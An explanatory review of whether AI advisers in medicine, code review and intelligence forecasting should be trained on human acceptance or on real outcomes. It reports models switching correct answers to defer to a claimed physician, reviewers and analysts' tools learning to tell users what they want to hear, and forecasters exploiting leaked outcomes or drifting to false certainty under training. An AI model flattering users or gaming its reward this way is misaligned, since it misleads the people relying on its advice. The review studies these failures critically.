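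The model's deference to status is harder to defend. In a separate test, the researchers told the models that the physician had been right in all nine previous cases and the AI wrong in all nine. GPT-4o then changed 12.0% of correct answers to wrong ones and 59.1% of wrong answers to correct ones. The figures were 11.1% and 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, and 4.8% and 32.5% for Alibaba's Qwen3.7-plus. A good record is a sensible reason to trust somebody, but the models had no evidence of the physician's record beyond the researchers' claim.

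Agreement among physicians also swayed GPT-4o. One physician who named a wrong answer without an argument changed 1.4% of the model's correct answers, while three who agreed with each other changed 22.0%. When the researchers added that a current guideline supported the model's original answer, the figure for three physicians fell to 0.7%. The model could not check that guideline, so the same claim would protect a wrong answer just as well.

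The study used exam questions and scripted doctors, and it didn't investigate how training had produced the behaviour. It does show what an acceptance reward could reinforce, and why developers should score the answer the AI gave before the doctor objected.

### When the doctor gives way to the AI

Doctors also abandon correct judgments. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% and 46% correctly.

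Wrong advice from a language model can also make doctors' diagnoses less accurate. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors written cases along with advice from a chatbot. One group got sound advice in every case, while the other got advice with deliberate errors in half the cases. The second group's diagnostic scores were about 14 percentage points lower, even though all the doctors had taken a course on using AI.

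In both experiments the researchers chose how often the AI was wrong, so the results don't show how many mistakes doctors make with real systems. They do show that acceptance can be the least reliable sign of good advice among less experienced doctors, who are less able to reject bad advice. These doctors also have more to gain from good advice.

Doctors dismiss over 90% of some drug alerts, yet in these experiments they adopt many wrong suggestions about mammograms. The way the advice reaches them may explain the difference. A drug alert interrupts a decision the doctor has already made, often after many other alerts that day, whereas a suggested classification arrives while the radiologist is still deciding. An acceptance rate therefore partly measures the timing and design of the software, and a developer could raise it by changing either without improving the advice.

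### The missing trial

None of these studies isolates the effect of the training target. The systems differ in their tasks, their users and what researchers measured:

| System | What developers trained or adjusted it on | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese alert filter | Whether doctors accepted the alert | How well it predicted their responses |
| New York vaccine filter | Any response to the alert, or a vaccine order | Alerts, responses and vaccine orders |
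| MASAI's mammography AI | Over 200,000 examinations | Cancers found at screening and over the next two years |
| AI Consult | No training for the task; instructions adjusted after clinicians' feedback | Errors in notes, then treatment failure |

MASAI's better results may be due to better labels or to an easier task. The radiologists in MASAI looked at one kind of image for one disease, whereas a clinical officer using AI Consult may see anything from malaria to a heart defect. AI Consult's results can't show whether better labels help either, because nobody trained the tool on clinicians' acceptance or on patients' outcomes.

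A direct test would use two versions of one alert filter, with the same design and patient data. Developers would train one to predict whether the doctor will accept the alert, and the other to predict whether the patient will come to harm without it. They would set both to show the same number of alerts, since otherwise one might look better because it interrupted doctors less. A hospital would then randomly assign doctors to one version and count the patients in each group who were harmed by their medicines.

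A trial that measured serious harm would have to be very large, because such harm is rare. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that even their trial would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in it. A hospital could start more cheaply by running both filters silently on the same prescriptions. Pharmacists could then review a sample of the alerts that only one filter would show, without knowing which filter chose them or what the doctor did. This wouldn't prove that either filter saves lives, but it would show how many important warnings a hospital loses by training its filter on acceptance.

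## What does the evidence from code review show?

Whether programmers act on an AI reviewer's comments is a good measure of how many unhelpful comments it makes, but it reveals little about the bugs the reviewer misses. It also counts correct comments as mistakes when programmers don't want them. Cursor has mainly used this measure to improve its AI reviewer, Bugbot, and the results look good by the same measure. But nobody seems to have published a study that tracks whether a reviewer's comments are borne out by later bugs in software that people are using.

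### How Cursor tunes Bugbot

Cursor's Bugbot reads each proposed code change and comments on logic errors, slow code and security holes. At first, Cursor's engineers compared versions of Bugbot by asking colleagues which one raised fewer false alarms. Kaplan's *Building a better Bugbot* explains how they replaced these impressions with a resolution rate, the share of Bugbot's comments that the programmer addresses before merging the change. A language model reads the final code and decides which comments the programmer addressed. When Cursor checked these decisions with the programmers involved, nearly all were right.

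Cursor then used the rate to choose between versions. The team would change the instructions, the underlying model or the tools, and release the new version if the resolution rate rose. It also tested versions on BugBench, a set of real code changes in which people had marked the bugs, though Kaplan gives no scores from it. The team ran 40 major experiments between July 2025 and January 2026:

| Average per review | July 2025 | January 2026 |
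|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Resolution rate | 52% | Over 70% |
| Reported bugs that programmers resolved | About 0.2 | About 0.5 |
| Reported bugs that they didn't resolve | About 0.2 | About 0.2 |

An adviser can raise its acceptance rate by withholding anything doubtful, but Bugbot reported more bugs. When a redesign that let it explore the code for itself made it too cautious, Cursor's engineers told it to investigate every suspicious pattern and report potential problems even when it wasn't sure. The extra bugs may still have been easier ones, since the figures don't show how serious they were.

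By the time of Zhao, in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, the rate had reached 78.13% across 50,310 changes in public projects. Cursor had also begun to let Bugbot learn from individual projects between releases. It uses three signals:

- **Reactions to its comments.** A downvote means that somebody didn't find the comment useful.
- **Replies.** Programmers may explain what was wrong with a comment.
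- **Human reviewers' comments.** These can point out problems that Bugbot missed.

Bugbot turns these signals into candidate rules and checks them against new changes. It activates rules that gather enough support and disables those that keep getting negative responses. Programmers can also edit or delete rules. More than 110,000 projects had switched the feature on, producing over 44,000 rules. The rules are extra instructions that don't change the model's weights, but they also steer Bugbot towards comments that people accept.

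Of the three signals, only human reviewers' comments can directly reveal a bug that Bugbot missed, and these comments are scarce. *CODEREVIEWBENCH* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) examined about 518,000 merged changes that AI tools had reviewed. In 84% of them, nobody except the change's author commented after the AI did.

### Were the unresolved comments false alarms?

Zhao writes that programmers resolved 52% of the bugs Bugbot reported at launch, "indicating the rest were false positives". Kaplan, in *Closing the code review loop with Bugbot Autofix*, likewise treats a later rise in the resolution rate to 76% as a sign of fewer false positives. Some of the unresolved reports were surely false alarms, but programmers also have reasons to leave a correct report unresolved.

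Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, studied 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, a popular AI reviewer, that had drawn a reply from a programmer. Programmers accepted 36.4% of the comments, discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%. Their replies gave these reasons for rejection:

| Reason | Share of rejections |
|---|---|
| The problem didn't exist | 43.3% |
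| The programmer had accepted the flaw on purpose | 23.7% |
| The programmer preferred to write the code another way | 18.3% |
| The suggestion went beyond the purpose of the change | 10.0% |
| Somebody had already dealt with the problem or was doing so | 4.7% |

Treating every rejection as a false alarm would give 17,500 false alarms instead of 7,570. In one case, CodeRabbit asked for error handling around a server request, and the programmer replied that the team didn't want any during the prototype phase. The advice was sound but came too early. A system like Bugbot's could learn a narrow rule about prototypes from that reply, but if it saw only a downvote, it might learn to stop asking for error handling anywhere in the project.

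Only 9% of CodeRabbit's comments received a reply, and the results may be different for the rest. A language model classified most of the replies, and whether a problem existed was judged by what the programmer said.

A second study, *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), collected 54,713 code review comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex on popular Python projects. The researchers read 470 discussions that nobody had marked as resolved. In 114, the programmer had accepted the comment, often replying "Fixed" without closing the discussion. In 112, the programmer had written the code that way on purpose. The comment was incorrect in only 67. For Cursor's reviewer alone, 31 comments were accepted, 48 were about intentional choices and 19 were incorrect.

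Cursor's method would probably count the 31 accepted comments correctly, because it checks the code rather than whether somebody closed the discussion. It would still count the 48 deliberate choices as false alarms. The true share of false alarms at launch was therefore probably well below 48%, unless programmers were also changing a lot of correct code. The later rise in the resolution rate may likewise reflect both fewer false alarms and fewer correct comments that programmers didn't want.

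### OpenAI's formula

OpenAI starts from the value of a correct finding. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, want the company's reviewer to choose findings that maximize

P(correct) × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − P(incorrect) × (cost of a false alarm).

Suppose that checking a comment takes a programmer 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20. If a comment warns of a crash that would take two hours to sort out later, and it has a 50% chance of being right, its expected value is

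0.5 × 120 − 10 − 0.5 × 20 = 40 minutes.

At a 10% chance, the value is 12 − 10 − 18, or −16 minutes, so the reviewer should say nothing. The break-even chance depends on how much damage the bug would do:

| Finding, if correct | Time saved | Chance of being right needed to justify a comment |
|---|---|---|
| Security hole | 100 hours | 0.5% |
| Crash | 2 hours | 21% |
| Confusing variable name | 15 minutes | 86% |
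| Typing error in a note | 5 minutes | Never worth it |

The last row fits OpenAI's warning that a correct comment about style can do more harm than good. OpenAI's formula uses the chance that a finding is correct, while Cursor's reward for code suggestions uses the chance that a suggestion is accepted. Under OpenAI's formula, a false finding therefore gains nothing from being convincing. But a correct finding saves nothing if the programmer ignores it, so a fuller formula would also multiply the saving by the chance that the programmer acts on it.

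OpenAI favoured precision (the share of comments that are right) over recall (the share of real bugs that the reviewer finds). It accepted a modest loss of recall because programmers stop using a slow or noisy reviewer. This trade-off is sensible for everyday bugs, but under the formula even a 1% suspicion of a rare disaster can be worth reporting. Users can partly compensate by instructing the reviewer to report more in sensitive parts of a program.

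At OpenAI, programmers change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. OpenAI doesn't conclude that the other 47.3% are false alarms, as Cursor's reasoning would imply. It also warns that teams could come to treat a clean review as a guarantee that the code is safe. Acceptance rates can't reveal this danger, because a review with no comments gives the programmer nothing to accept or reject.

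### What did OpenAI train its reviewer on?

Trębacz and colleagues say that OpenAI trained the reviewer as part of two of its coding models, GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and aimed for a higher ratio of useful comments to noise. People evaluated its comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. Comments from the specially trained model were less likely to be incorrect or unimportant than those from GPT-5. Trębacz and colleagues don't disclose the reward used in training, where the labels came from or whether programmers' reactions played any part.

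In a talk titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz lists what OpenAI can measure once people use its code reviewer, including positive reactions and comments that lead to a code change. Trębacz describes this as an opportunity to get "extra training signals". This shows that OpenAI was interested in training on acceptance, but not that it had done so. Trębacz also warns that such measures could make the company focus on what it can measure, at the expense of the worst cases.

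According to the talk, Trębacz several times thought a comment from the reviewer was mistaken and found out that it was right only after investigating for an hour. An acceptance label based on a thumbs-down in the first minute would have marked a correct comment as bad. The experienced engineers OpenAI hired to judge comments also found the task hard, because they hadn't written the code and weren't responsible for maintaining it.

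### The case for trusting the programmer

Zhang and colleagues give that difficulty as their main reason for relying on programmers. Their benchmark, CodeReviewBench, counts a suggestion as useful if the programmer acts on it. The November 2026 paper covers more than 500,000 changes and 18 AI reviewers. A language model lists the reviewer's suggestions and the problems the programmer later fixed, then matches the two lists. Precision is the share of suggestions that match a fix, and recall is the share of fixes that match a suggestion.

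Zhang and colleagues argue that programmers know their project's priorities and decide what to fix, while outside experts have to guess. They also found gaps in the usual alternative, a fixed list of bugs compiled by experts. Their own list, which has 136 issues in 50 code changes, left out 41 concerns that at least three different AI reviewers had each raised. The team inspected some of these concerns and found that many were real bugs. At least three issues on the list were wrong or debatable.

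Experts assessed 150 comments to test whether programmers' actions reflect quality, and judged that 91 (60.7%) identified real issues. Across 11 reviewers, the experts' ratings and the benchmark's precision had a rank correlation of 0.69, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.

This support is weaker than it looks because the experts could see later edits to the code, including any fix the programmer had made. They rated 80 comments only partly accurate, and the team counted 55 of these as real issues because the expert had explained that a later edit dealt with the problem. More than half of the 91 "real issues" therefore depend partly on what the programmer did, so some of the agreement between experts and programmers results from how the issues were counted.

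A second comparison avoids this problem. The team ranked the same 11 reviewers by precision on the experts' fixed list, and the correlation with the ranking from programmers' actions was again 0.69. With so few reviewers, the plausible range is 0.12 to 0.94. The correlation supports using programmers' actions to tell a noisy reviewer from a precise one. It doesn't show how often the label on a single comment is right, which matters more for training.

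The two rankings no longer agreed when they were based on F1, a score that combines precision and recall; their correlation was −0.05. The two versions of recall measure different things because programmers fix selectively, while experts try to list everything. The version based on programmers' actions doesn't count a bug as missed if neither the AI nor the programmer notices it.

The benchmark also has commercial ties. Most of the team works for Martian, the company that funds and maintains it. One member works for Greptile and another for Augment. Both companies sell reviewers that the benchmark ranks, and the experts' list builds on data from both. Greptile's reviewer came second on precision. The team disclosed these interests and says it audited and revised the data.

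Results also vary with the way researchers count a resolved comment:

| Reviewer | Cursor's resolution rate | Discussions marked as resolved, in Cynthia and colleagues | CodeReviewBench precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Bugbot | 78.1% | 67.2% | 68.5% |
| Greptile | 63.5% | – | 72.8% |
| CodeRabbit | 49.0% | – | 55.4% |
| GitHub Copilot | 46.7% | 72.9% | 60.9% |
| Codex | 45.1% | 54.8% | 67.4% |
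| Gemini Code Assist | 30.9% | – | 65.1% |

Copilot scores higher than Cursor in the middle column but much lower in the first. Gemini's score in the last column is more than double its score in the first. The three sources cover different projects and periods, and CodeReviewBench leaves out changes with no activity after the review. Developers who train a reviewer on different measures from this set could reward different comments.

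### What would a reviewer learn from acceptance?

Zhang and colleagues tried training a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on programmers' responses. First it learned to imitate comments that programmers had acted on. Then it learned to prefer those comments to ignored ones by the same reviewer on the same change. For comparison, the team swapped the labels in the second stage, so that another copy learned to prefer the ignored comments. They ran the experiment once with whole changes and once with only the passage under discussion:

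| F1 against programmers' actions | Whole change | Passage only |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.530 | 0.526 |
| After imitating accepted comments | 0.562 | 0.413 |
| After the second stage, with real labels | 0.563 | 0.495 |
| After the second stage, with swapped labels | 0.502 | 0.409 |

Real labels beat swapped labels both times, so the model probably learned something from the real ones. But the test used only 60 changes, the margins of error overlap, and training on passages left the model worse than it started. The scores also measure agreement with programmers' actions, so they show that a model can learn what programmers act on, but not that it finds more real bugs. Scoring the trained models on the experts' list would have been a better test of whether they do.

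Zhang and colleagues argue that the benchmark is hard to game because a company would have to change how thousands of programmers respond. But a persuasive reviewer does change how programmers respond, so confident wording alone could raise its precision on this benchmark. They accept that a programmer acting on a comment doesn't prove the comment was valuable, and recommend using the scores alongside other evidence.

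Cynthia and colleagues found that programmers acted on 75.5% of review comments that included a ready-made code change, compared with 64.6% of the others. Clear and concise writing made little difference. Training on human acceptance would therefore probably encourage an AI reviewer to include ready-made changes. This is mostly welcome because it saves programmers work, but there is a risk that the reviewer also learns to favour problems that have a short fix.

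Atlassian found that programmers resolved between 36% and 43% of the comments its AI reviewer, Rovo Dev, made on readability, bugs and maintainability. They were less likely to resolve design comments straight away, since these often need broader changes or more discussion. Rovo Dev concentrates on the kinds of comment that programmers act on and leaves more of the design to human reviewers. This division of labour is reasonable as long as human reviewers still read the code.

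Lin and colleagues also trained small models to predict which CodeRabbit comments programmers would reject. The best reached an F1 of 76%, and the researchers suggest using such a model to hide comments before anyone sees them, much like the hospital alert filters. Even a filter that predicted every rejection correctly would have hidden 7,345 comments that the study classed as valid but at odds with the programmer's intentions or preferences, along with the 7,570 false alarms. Hiding a warning about a deliberate shortcut is riskier than hiding a comment about style, because the shortcut may outlast the prototype.

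### A resolved comment can leave the bug in place

Even when a programmer responds to a comment, the bug may survive. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a function that should accept only positive quantities:

1. A reviewer points out that the function accepts −3.
2. The programmer reformats the line. It looks different but behaves the same.
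3. The programmer blocks negative numbers, but zero still gets through.
4. The programmer moves the check into another function, which correctly rejects both. The bug is gone.
5. Somebody edits that other function, and it accepts zero again.

A simple rule would mark the comment as resolved at step 2, because the line no longer matches the one the reviewer commented on. Alenezi tested this rule on 441 simulated review comments covering 12 kinds of fault. The fault was still present at 631 points in these histories, and the rule wrongly marked the comment as resolved at 460 of them (72.9%).

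Alenezi scripted these synthetic histories to include cosmetic edits, partial fixes and later relapses, so the 72.9% depends on how often each appears. It doesn't estimate the error rate of Bugbot or any other product. Cursor's language model reads the code, so it probably wouldn't mistake reformatting for a fix, but it might accept the partial fix at step 3. A judgment made at merge time also can't detect a later relapse.

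Running the code works better, as long as the tests are good. Rerunning only the reviewer's example after each edit still missed 37% of the remaining faults, because a fix that blocks −3 may not block zero. Using three tests from the study's full set of checks reduced this to 11%.

An incomplete repair matters most when a company presents its resolution rate as a count of bugs fixed. For training, the label should record whether the review comment was correct, regardless of whether the programmer fixed the bug properly. The greater danger for training is that a careless labeling rule counts a wrong comment as correct when the programmer edits the same line for another reason.

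### How many bugs do reviewers miss?

Researchers can count the bugs a reviewer misses only in programs whose faults they already know, such as the programs with planted bugs that OpenAI used for CriticGPT in 2024. Trębacz and colleagues say that CriticGPT influenced the newer reviewer but was built for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for everyday use.

On short programs, current models find nearly all such bugs. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) tested six models on both correct and buggy programs in Python and Java. The models accepted about 1% of the buggy programs. They rejected 3.7% of the correct ones when asked only for a verdict, and 5.9% when also asked for an explanation and a fix.

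Farrag first had to correct the ground truth. The released code for checking one set of programs never ran the tests. Further checks then found defects in 79 programs that an earlier audit had judged correct. Without those corrections, a reviewer that found a real bug in one of these programs would have been penalized for it.

Larger programs are much harder to review. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined 90 AI-written changes to Django, a widely used framework for building websites. All had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and the researchers' checks. Three Claude models reviewed every change at three levels of effort. The best combination of model and effort level still accepted 45% of the wrong changes, and the worst accepted 78%.

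That best combination, Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort, shows that a reviewer can look excellent to its users and still miss many wrong changes. It rejected 30 of the 55 wrong changes and only 2 of the 35 correct ones, so 94% of its rejections were right. Programmers who checked those rejections carefully would accept nearly all of them. The 25 wrong changes it passed would not affect its resolution rate.

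The study's labels are open to dispute, though. For 32 of the 55 changes labelled wrong, the original request may not have required the behaviour the stricter test checked, so the reviewer may have been right to accept some of them. Also, two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose software runs an AI review before every code submission.

Trębacz and colleagues also tested OpenAI's reviewer on known bugs, but they used ones that people had already found in the company's code. They point out that this test can't show whether any new problems the reviewer reports are real. It also leaves out bugs that nobody has noticed, which are the ones a company most needs a reviewer to find.

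### Has anyone checked for later bugs?

The evidence closest to ground truth comes from Meta. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes RADAR, a system that has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Programmers reverted these changes a third as often as others, and the changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate. But RADAR selects low-risk changes, so they would have caused fewer incidents under any reviewer. The comparison also covers whole changes, so it can't show which review comments were right.

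OpenAI reports that fewer merged changes later needed a bug fix. It gives no figures and no comparison group, and its coding models were improving over the same period. Cursor's published results for Bugbot don't cover what happens after the programmer merges the change.

Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, used an automated code checker to compare programs before and after programmers merged bug fixes written by AI. They found that a successful merge didn't reliably indicate good code. Some of the fixes introduced new bugs, often severe ones. The study covers AI that writes code, not AI that reviews it, but human acceptance is an unreliable sign of quality for both.

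A company could test a reviewer directly by switching it off for a random sample of changes and counting the production bugs in each group. That would show whether the reviewer prevents bugs, but not which of its dismissed comments were correct. Running the code could show whether some of those comments were correct without waiting for a failure, and Kaplan says Cursor plans to let Bugbot verify its own reports this way.

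## What does the evidence from intelligence analysis show?

Governments can score many of their analysts' forecasts against later events. The most detailed study found the forecasts very accurate, but it could score only about 40% of the judgments in the intelligence reports it examined. Developers have also trained language models on thousands of forecasting questions with known answers, and by late 2026 the best AI systems predicted public events about as well as professional forecasters. But intelligence agencies have not said publicly what their own AI tools are trained on.

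### Two people to please

An intelligence analyst consults an AI adviser to write a report that somebody else will act on, whereas a doctor who consults one usually makes the decision. In *AI and Expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal, Martin describes intelligence as a kind of delegation, in which officials rely on an intelligence service to observe and interpret what they can't see for themselves. An adviser could therefore learn to give answers that please the analyst who uses it or the official who reads the report.

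An AI trained on human acceptance would confirm an analyst's hypothesis to please her. OODA Loop's *A Spy's Guide to Running AI* compares this to a human source who has learned the handler's preferences and reports whatever preserves the relationship. The AI would also support the policy an official already favours, to please that official.

The official's preferences can also reach the software through the analyst. Suppose a minister has staked a lot on a ceasefire, and the AI's draft gives it a 30% chance. The analyst expects trouble over that figure, so she asks for new drafts until one says the talks "could succeed". The log now contains a rejected draft and an accepted one. A model trained on it would learn what the minister wants to hear, even though the minister never used the software.

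ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, forbids analysts to shape an assessment for a particular audience, agenda or policy. Analysts who think somebody has politicized their work can complain to an independent ombuds. The National Intelligence University traces the standards partly to the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, after which Congress ordered checks on the quality of analysis. The estimate's errors don't prove that analysts were trying to please anyone, since honest analysts can also be wrong.

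The directive also tells analysts to make their reports relevant to the officials who read them. An official's complaint that a report answered the wrong question is therefore useful feedback, unlike a complaint that the probability was unwelcome.

### Putting numbers on words

In 1961, US military planners told President Kennedy that the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had "a fair chance" of success. The report's author meant that the odds were not too good, but Kennedy took the phrase as encouragement. To prevent such misunderstandings, the directive gives each expression of likelihood a range:

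| Probability | Permitted terms |
|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance, remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely, highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely, improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance, roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely, probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely, highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain, nearly certain |

The directive requires analysts not to avoid a difficult judgment just to reduce the risk of being wrong, and to write clearly enough for somebody to check the judgment later. It also requires agencies to review their reports against its standards, but it doesn't explicitly require them to compare forecasts with outcomes.

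The ranges are still too wide for training. The Brier score is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. If an event that an analyst called "likely" happens, the score is 0.20 if "likely" meant 55% and 0.04 if it meant 80%. An evaluator who picks the number after the event can therefore make the analyst look better or worse.

Researchers compared the US intelligence agencies' internal prediction market with written intelligence reports by having people read the reports and estimate the probabilities they implied. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, a commentary on the comparison, points out that these estimates closely tracked the readers' personal forecasts, so the readers may have been giving their own opinions. Their personal forecasts after reading the reports were also slightly more accurate than the market, so the reports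 may have been more useful than the comparison suggested.

### How a judgment becomes a question

Even a forecast with a number may need rewriting before anyone can score it. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, give a real example in which an analyst saw a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. A developer could turn it into a training question as follows:

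1. **Choose an event that outsiders can observe.** A government can decide on war in secret and then change its mind, so the question should be about the attack.
2. **Define the event.** For example, at least 1,000 troops from one country enter the other without permission.
3. **Set the dates.** The attack must begin between 1 January and 30 June.
4. **Name the source that will settle the question, and a person to rule on doubtful cases.** Neither should depend on the adviser.
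5. **Store the forecast, 10%, before the period begins.** The Brier score will be 0.01 if there is no invasion and 0.81 if there is one.

The new question is easier to score but narrower, because it would exclude a war fought entirely with missiles. Adding questions about missile strikes and a naval blockade would cover more of what the minister cares about.

Some intelligence judgments are hard to check against outcomes. Whether a country has restarted a hidden weapons programme may stay secret for decades, and governments may still dispute the answer when the evidence comes out. A correct warning may also lead a government to prevent the event, which can make the warning look wrong.

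### Six years of Canadian forecasts

Mandel and Barnes give an idea of how much analysis has a usable outcome. They studied reports that 15 Canadian government analysts wrote about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts put probabilities in the internal versions of their reports but left them out of the finished ones. Two experts from outside the analysts' division then established what had happened.

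| Stage | Judgments left |
|---|---|
| All judgments | 3,881 |
| Forecasts that didn't depend on some other event | 2,315 |
| Forecasts with a numerical probability | 1,943 |
| Forecasts with a clear outcome | 1,562 |
| Forecasts in the final analysis | 1,514 |

A quarter of the original judgments were explanations, such as the probable cause of a past event, and 15% were conditional forecasts of the form "if X happens, Y is likely". Among the forecasts with numbers, about 20% had an ambiguous outcome, usually because the analyst hadn't defined the event precisely enough.

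The remaining forecasts were very accurate. In 94% of cases, the analyst had put the probability on the correct side of 50%. The average Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for giving every event a probability equal to the overall share of events that happened. The score rose only to 0.090 when Mandel and Barnes included the ambiguous outcomes with partial credit, so excluding those cases doesn't explain the result.

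The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Things they considered 75% likely happened more often than that. Mandel and Barnes corrected much of this by moving each forecast closer to 0% or 100%, for example from 75% to 90%. This reduced the average gap between forecast and reality from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. They fitted the correction to the same forecasts they tested it on, so it might work less well on new ones. It also turned 90% into 100%, and the US scale doesn't allow forecasts of certainty.

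If an AI adviser correctly says 90% when an analyst would have said 75%, it will look overconfident to her. If she rejects its more extreme forecasts, a model trained on her acceptance will learn to make forecasts as underconfident as hers, while a model trained on outcomes would learn to say 90%.

The analysts were more underconfident on questions that mattered more to policy. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts are careful because they must defend their work to several sceptical audiences, including managers and officials. If so, wanting acceptance doesn't always lead to exaggeration, and sceptical readers may encourage caution. But the study didn't vary the audience, so it can't confirm this explanation.

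A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 more forecasts and scored the 2,013 that used verbal probabilities researchers could translate into numbers. These were also accurate and underconfident, and the study found no evidence that the analysts had mainly picked easy topics.

Intelligence agencies rarely keep records of how accurate their analysts' forecasts are. Mandel and Barnes give several reasons, including analysts' dislike of numbers, agencies' failure to track outcomes and perhaps some fear of what the scores would show, but none of these makes scoring impossible.

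### Forecasting tournaments

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, paid for a larger test, a forecasting tournament for people outside government. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) covers two years of the tournament, in which 743 participants made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events. Unlike the Canadian analysts, the participants answered questions set by the organizers, so they couldn't improve their scores by choosing easy topics.

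Some forecasters were consistently more accurate than others, which would be unlikely if success were mostly luck. Accurate forecasters tended to be intelligent, politically knowledgeable and open-minded. Training in probability and working in teams also helped. Pharmacy Times' *Teams Better Than Individuals at Intelligence Analysis, Research Finds* reports an advantage of roughly 10% for teams.

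The participants knew more about politics than most people, and the organizers asked only questions that could have a clear answer. The tournament shows that outcome scores can identify skill and help researchers find ways to improve it, but not that every question a minister asks would suit a tournament.

### Training a model on resolved questions

The same kind of score can train a language model. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) collected 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. For each question, they picked a random date before it closed and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model wrote out its reasoning and gave a probability, and its reward was the negative Brier score. The team later added 100,000 automatically generated questions.

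They tested the model on 1,265 new questions, combining seven of its forecasts for each:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Average calibration gap |
|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 | 8.9 points |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 9.3 points |
| The model after training | 0.190 | 6.2 points |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 4.3 points |

The trained model had only 14 billion parameters, yet it beat o1, then one of the strongest models available. It was still much less accurate than the market. Several of the researchers worked for Lightning Rod Labs, the company whose software generated the extra questions.

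A proper scoring rule didn't guarantee honest forecasts in this experiment. The team first tried GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same question and divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. This division makes a very large error count about as much as a tiny one.

Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and the model tries forecasts of 90% and 100%. If the event happens, the 100% forecast scores better by 0.01. If it doesn't, the 100% forecast scores worse by 0.19. On average, the honest forecast wins:

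0.9 × 0.01 − 0.1 × 0.19 = −0.01.

After the division, however, each difference becomes 2, whichever way the event turns out. The average advantage of the 100% forecast is then

0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6,

so training pushes the model towards false certainty. In the experiment, 39.3% of the GRPO model's forecasts were within 10 points of 0% or 100%. When Turtel and colleagues removed the division, the share fell to 7.9%, but the model sometimes produced gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. They then added penalties for such text.

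Later work supports the basic approach. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained versions of a model with different proper scoring rules and tested them on 965 new questions. Every version had a better Brier score than the original model, but not every improvement was statistically significant. The version trained on the Brier score did best on that measure, and one trained on a logarithmic score was the best calibrated.

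Developers can also go beyond yes-or-no questions. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) has the model name an answer, such as the winner of an election, and state its confidence, p. A right answer scores −(1 − p)² and a wrong one −1 − p². This is Damani and colleagues' reward minus 1, so it gives the model the same incentives.

### Keeping the answer out of the question

Training on past events works only if the model has no access to their outcomes. *AlphaBet* (2026) proves that honest forecasts maximize the model's reward, but the proof assumes that no outcomes leak. If a leaked article reveals the result, the model can get a higher reward by repeating that result than by learning to forecast.

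Answers can leak in subtle ways. For example, a question written in 2024 might ask whether a president will resign before 2030. If it appears in a collection of resolved questions in 2025, the answer must be yes, because a "no" could not be confirmed until 2030. Turtel and colleagues therefore restricted their test to questions originally due to close by the time they assembled it. They also used another model to check the news for leaked information, and made sure that every test forecast came after the last training question had resolved.

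Xu et al. (2026) warn in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that the model may also have read about the event during its original training. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) avoids this by using only questions whose forecast dates and outcomes came after the model's release. It trained the model on 2,113 such questions. Because this model searches for its own evidence, the developers also had to filter later information out of the search results.

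*FutureWorld* (2026) has the model forecast events that haven't happened yet and rewards it once the outcomes are known. The answers can't leak because they don't exist when the model makes its forecasts, but training has to wait for the events. *FutureWorld* notes that one rival live system instead grades the model's reasoning against a rubric. That may be quicker, but it rewards reasoning that looks good to the grader, which may not be the reasoning that predicts events best.

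### AI forecasters in 2026

The forecasting website Metaculus has repeatedly compared a team of AI systems with a team of 10 professional forecasters. In spring 2026 the teams answered the same 99 questions, and Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the AI systems couldn't copy them. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the AI team's average score against the professionals in each tournament, where 0 means equal accuracy:

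| Tournament | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
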